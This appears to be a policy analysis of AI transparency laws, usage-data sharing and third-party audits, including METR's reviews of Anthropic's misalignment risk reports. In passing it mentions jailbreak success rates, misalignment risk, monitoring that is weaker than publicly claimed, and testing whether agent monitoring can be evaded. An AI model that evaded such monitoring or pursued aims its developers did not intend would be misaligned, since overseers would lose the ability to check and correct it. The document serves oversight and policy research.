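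California's SB 53 went further than CDT had asked in one respect, by covering risks from models that developers use internally. Companies increasingly use their most capable models to automate AI research, before or without releasing them. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers should disclose such models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. CDT's timetable of releases and periodic updates doesn't clearly cover a model that is never released. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The public cannot obtain these summaries, because the law exempts them from public-records requests.

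Some evidence suggests that developers can document far more when they plan for it. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 documentation criteria from the EU AI Act. The average was 26.9 out of 42, but Apertus 70B, which Swiss AI designed with the Act in mind, scored 38. Many of the highest-scoring models were small or openly available, so the result is less informative about the leading commercial systems.

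### Enforcement and federal preemption

New York is preparing to enforce its law. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large developers must register by 1 January and that the attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November 2026. In civil actions, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These sums are small for a company with revenue above $500 million, so the embarrassment of a public case may be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

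The federal government poses the larger threat to both state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law. Congress can override state laws, but 張 notes that as of 4 November 2026 it had passed no law setting general rules for private AI systems.

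Two draft bills would change that. A bipartisan House proposal from June 2026 would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws.

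CDT wrote in its comments that state regulators have a "vital role" in securing transparency. But its reasoning implies that what developers must disclose matters more than which government requires it. A federal law that required replicable test results would give CDT more of what it asked for than SB 53 does, while one that accepted a risk rating alone would give it less.

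## How researchers and assessors could check a company's claims

Under the American laws, the public mostly sees summaries written by a company's own staff. Checking them requires other evidence, and Nicholas (2024) argued in *Grounding AI Policy* that the biggest gap was in usage data. CDT's research team published the report, with contributions from Bogen, Bankston and Winecoff.

Testers can show that a chatbot gives wrong answers to questions about voting, but not how many voters ask it those questions. After researchers reported such errors in 2024, Google stopped Gemini from answering election questions worldwide. Nobody outside Google could tell whether this did more to protect people from misinformation or to keep them from learning about elections. Nicholas found that the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and Grok all monitored how people used their products, but none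 had publicly shared chat logs with outside researchers.

They had some good reasons. People ask chatbots about their health and paste in their employers' source code. Rivals could also train on the logs. In 2023, Berkeley researchers spent about $300 training an open model on 70,000 conversations that users had shared. They reported that it reached about 90% of ChatGPT's quality, with GPT-4 as the judge.

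### Three ways to share usage data

Nicholas first suggests that users donate their own chats, which raises the fewest privacy concerns because they consent. A company could build a tool for donations, but it would then control what researchers get, and might let users donate only their last five conversations. Researchers can avoid this with a browser extension that copies what a user sees, though it may break when the company redesigns its site, and the company may sue. The WildChat project gave people free access to GPT-4 in return for their conversations, and found that publicly available jailbreak prompts worked 70% of the time. But donors may not resemble other users, and people who accept an offer like WildChat's probably use chatbots differently from paying customers.

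Companies could instead publish statistics, such as how often people ask for medical or financial advice. This exposes little about any individual, but the company controls the method and can turn the report into marketing. Nicholas wants outside experts to help choose the questions the statistics should answer. Even an honest company may misread the results, since a rise in questions about a disease could come from patients or from people testing the chatbot after a news story.

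The third option is to let researchers analyse the company's own logs. They would not depend on volunteers or on the company's choice of statistics, but most users would not have agreed to take part. To protect privacy, a company could keep the raw data in a secure environment, add random noise to the results to hide individuals, or run the researchers' queries itself. Nicholas was unsure that any of these would protect privacy well enough and recommended pilots.

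### Anthropic's pilot

Anthropic ran such a pilot in spring 2026. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations without reading any of them. The researchers wrote questions such as "What type of guidance is this person asking for?" Claude answered them for every conversation, and software grouped the answers. The researchers saw only the groups and their sizes.

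The Stanford team found that in over half of the conversations, people gave Claude consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such tasks for themselves. Nicholas hoped for findings like this because policymakers can use them to see where a chatbot's mistakes could matter.

Nicholas had warned against giving companies final approval over research. Anthropic limited its review to privacy, information that could help people misuse Claude, confidential information and accuracy. Its contracts let the researchers publish inconvenient findings. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the company asked for corrections only to descriptions of its method. It altered or withheld 1.8% to 3.3% of the groups of open-ended answers in each study, mostly because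 they described ways around its safeguards. It also removed one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the wording had produced misleading groups.

The privacy protection seems to have worked. Anthropic gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the results, and they failed. They did link one group of conversations to a popular open-source project, so Anthropic plans to require more users in each group.

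But the same protection makes errors hard to catch. If Claude is asked to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one even where nothing went wrong. Anthropic's staff normally refine a question over several weeks, but the outside teams had to practise on WildChat, where people chat more casually than Claude's users do. Some questions that worked there gave misleading results on the real data.

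The study also left out business and developer accounts, and Anthropic chose partners it already knew. Anthropic drew the samples and ran the software itself, so the researchers had to trust that it had done both properly. This arrangement may be fine for studying how people use Claude, but it is a weak way to check a claim that Anthropic has a strong interest in defending. Anthropic calls the process slow and resource-intensive, and hasn't yet decided whether it can expand it.

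### Legal protection and early access

Researchers who work without a company's permission may need legal protection. New York University's Ad Observer let Facebook users donate data on the political ads they saw, with their explicit consent and after an independent privacy audit. Facebook shut it down in 2021, citing its terms of service and a privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. The commission replied that the settlement did not require the shutdown, and accused Facebook of using privacy as a pretext. Nicholas wants lawmakers to protect good-faith researchers who collect chats with users' permission, and to protect companies that allow it.

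CDT also supports a broader safe harbor, which would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits or account bans for testing AI systems. A safe harbor doesn't give researchers access to unreleased models, so CDT supports giving qualified evaluators access before release, when the developer can still fix a fault or hold the model back. But if the developer alone decides who is qualified, it can exclude its toughest critics.

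### What an assessment can establish

People use words such as "audit" and "red-teaming" for quite different exercises. In *Assessing AI*, Bogen (2025) sorts these exercises by how broad their questions are and how independent the assessors are.

Assessors could examine a chatbot that gives medical advice in four ways. An exploratory assessment looks for any harm the chatbot might cause. It can reveal unexpected dangers, but it can't certify that the product is safe. A structured assessment works through an agreed list of harms, which makes coverage more consistent but may miss harms that aren't on the list. A focused assessment might use several methods to investigate whether women get worse advice than men. A specific assessment measures the chatbot against a fixed requirement, such as a maximum difference in error rates. A regulator can easily act on that result, but a chatbot that gives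 equally dangerous advice to everyone could still pass.

Bogen describes three degrees of independence. A company that assesses itself has the best access, can fix problems early, and leaves records for later auditors, but outsiders have little reason to trust its conclusions. At the middle level, a credible assessor with little stake in the result verifies particular claims. This gives outsiders more confidence, but the company may still control which systems and questions the assessor examines. The most independent assessors choose their own questions and describe their findings as they like. They are the most likely to expose a risk the company has neglected, but they may have much less inside information.

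Bogen recommends that evaluators decide what result would worry them before they run a test, and disclose their methods and the model version they tested. Otherwise a company could see a bad score and then declare it acceptable, or use a report on an old model to reassure customers about a new one. She also warns against focusing on specific tests at the expense of broader inquiry.

### The proposals of 2026 and New York's hiring audits

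By September 2026 many policymakers and companies wanted third-party assessment, but they meant different things by it. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), written by Bogen and two colleagues, distinguishes five kinds of proposal:

- independent audits of AI in certain uses;
- a market of independent verification organizations (IVOs), private assessors that certify models against particular claims or requirements;
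- a single independent or semi-independent body that tests models;
- a government body that approves systems before release;
- outside assessors who work inside AI companies.

In CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the same three authors write that outside review could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in wider expertise. They also call it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. They fear that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important causes of risk, or protect AI companies more than the public.

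Their example is a 2021 New York City law that requires employers using automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit from a third party and publish the results. The audit compares outcomes by race and gender, so it doesn't cover other kinds of discrimination, such as discrimination against disabled applicants (*Null Compliance*, 2024).

Employers can also avoid the audit. The city's draft rules covered a tool only if it substantially assisted or replaced human judgement "with no other factors considered". At a hearing in January 2023, seven of ten speakers said this was too narrow, according to HR Brew (2023). Guru Sethupathy, whose company sells AI audits and so has a commercial interest in wider rules, told the human-resources association SHRM that employers could easily get around the law by saying that a human was involved somewhere. CDT's Matthew Scherer was just as critical.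 He said "god help us if this is the model" for regulating such tools, in Axios' *NYC law promises to regulate AI in hiring, but leaves crucial gaps* (2023).

The law's failure is weak evidence about whether auditors can do good work, because so many employers could avoid hiring one. Lawmakers can fix that problem. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will apply to frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, which is much harder to dispute than whether a recruiter really made the decision. From 2028, these developers must commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

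### Private assessors and deeper audits

One argument for IVOs is that private assessors could specialise, and could perhaps hire technical staff faster than a government agency. A certificate would also help customers who can't judge a safety test themselves. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025), written with members of the lab, describes current AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and examines whether professional standards could improve it.

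Developers might choose lenient assessors. If a company pays for its own certificate and can switch assessors the next year, an assessor that fails too many models will lose business. A lenient assessor's certificate could protect the company in court without making anyone safer. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund assessors. This would address the conflict of interest directly, though the body would need a source of money that AI companies couldn't threaten to withdraw.

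Supporters of deeper audits worry more about access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, and 47 co-authors, argues that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate. The paper calls for secure access to non-public information and defines four AI Assurance Levels. Levels like these could stop a company from presenting a quick check as a thorough audit.

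Assessors can get access without revealing their methods to the company. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes a pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts. Hiding the prompts keeps a developer from training its model to answer them. Secrecy matters even more in cybersecurity tests, where the prompts may be sensitive.

The lab's objection about measurement still applies. An auditor with complete access can confirm that a company ran a test honestly and got the score it reported, but if the test measures the wrong thing, the audit gives people more confidence in a misleading number. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests that outside evaluators also check whether internal tests are good measures of the relevant risks. This is more useful than confirming scores, but it takes more expertise and leaves more room for disagreement. Graded audits are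 compatible with the lab's caution as long as people keep questioning the tests even when a company gets a high grade.

Assessors working inside companies would have the deepest access. They could watch models develop during training, follow decisions and speak directly to employees, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, even though the company says pooled or government funding would be better.

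More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter calling for evaluators to keep full editorial control and have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Even good rules on ownership and payment may miss subtler pressures. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the forum's separate independence standard because its employment check overlooks pending job offers. He adds that the standard can't address an evaluator's fear of losing future access. Embedded evaluators are especially exposed to that fear because they can't work without access.

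### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Private evidence can add to an outside check, as METR's work at Anthropic shows. In August 2026, Anthropic published a Risk Report arguing that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using the company's internal version of the report.

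The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to its safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

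This strongly supports letting outsiders see more than a company publishes. A careful reader of the public report could have criticised its reasoning, but would probably have overestimated the monitoring. The same evidence also shows why a single verdict of "low risk" can mislead. If the risk is low because the models are not yet very capable, it could rise with the next model even if the safeguards stay the same.

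Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight", and they relied on Anthropic's document without inspecting the monitoring themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither, but the public can't know whether a company with a veto has suppressed a harsher review by someone else.

Anthropic has since offered better terms. It gave a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team has six evaluators, and Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). The prospect of deeper access did not stop METR from publishing its critical October review five days after Anthropic's announcement.

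The first results under the new arrangement came in November, when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and which conclusions depended on it. Deeper access made METR better informed, but the public now had to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's.

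### What an outsider could verify

The access an assessor needs depends on the claim. Testing a model may require only the ability to query it, but checking how a company made a decision requires access to its internal records and the people who wrote them.

| Company's claim | Access an assessor would need | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model did well on a safety test | The test method and the version due for release | The test measures the wrong thing, or an update changes the model |
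| Safeguards prevent misuse | The whole product, with permission to attack it | Real attackers try something the assessor didn't |
| People rarely use the product for a risky purpose | Queries on chat logs, and a check on how the company drew the sample | Chats don't reveal what users intend |
| Staff followed the release procedure | Dated internal records and private interviews | Staff discussed the worst findings without writing them down |
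| The company monitors its own AI agents well | Monitoring logs, incident records and permission to try to evade the monitoring | Incidents that escaped monitoring leave no record |
| The remaining risk was acceptable | All the evidence and the reasoning behind the decision | People disagree about how much risk is acceptable |

For the last claim, an assessor can check whether the company considered the evidence and applied its own threshold, but can't prove that the threshold was right. Assessors and companies can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought that those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.
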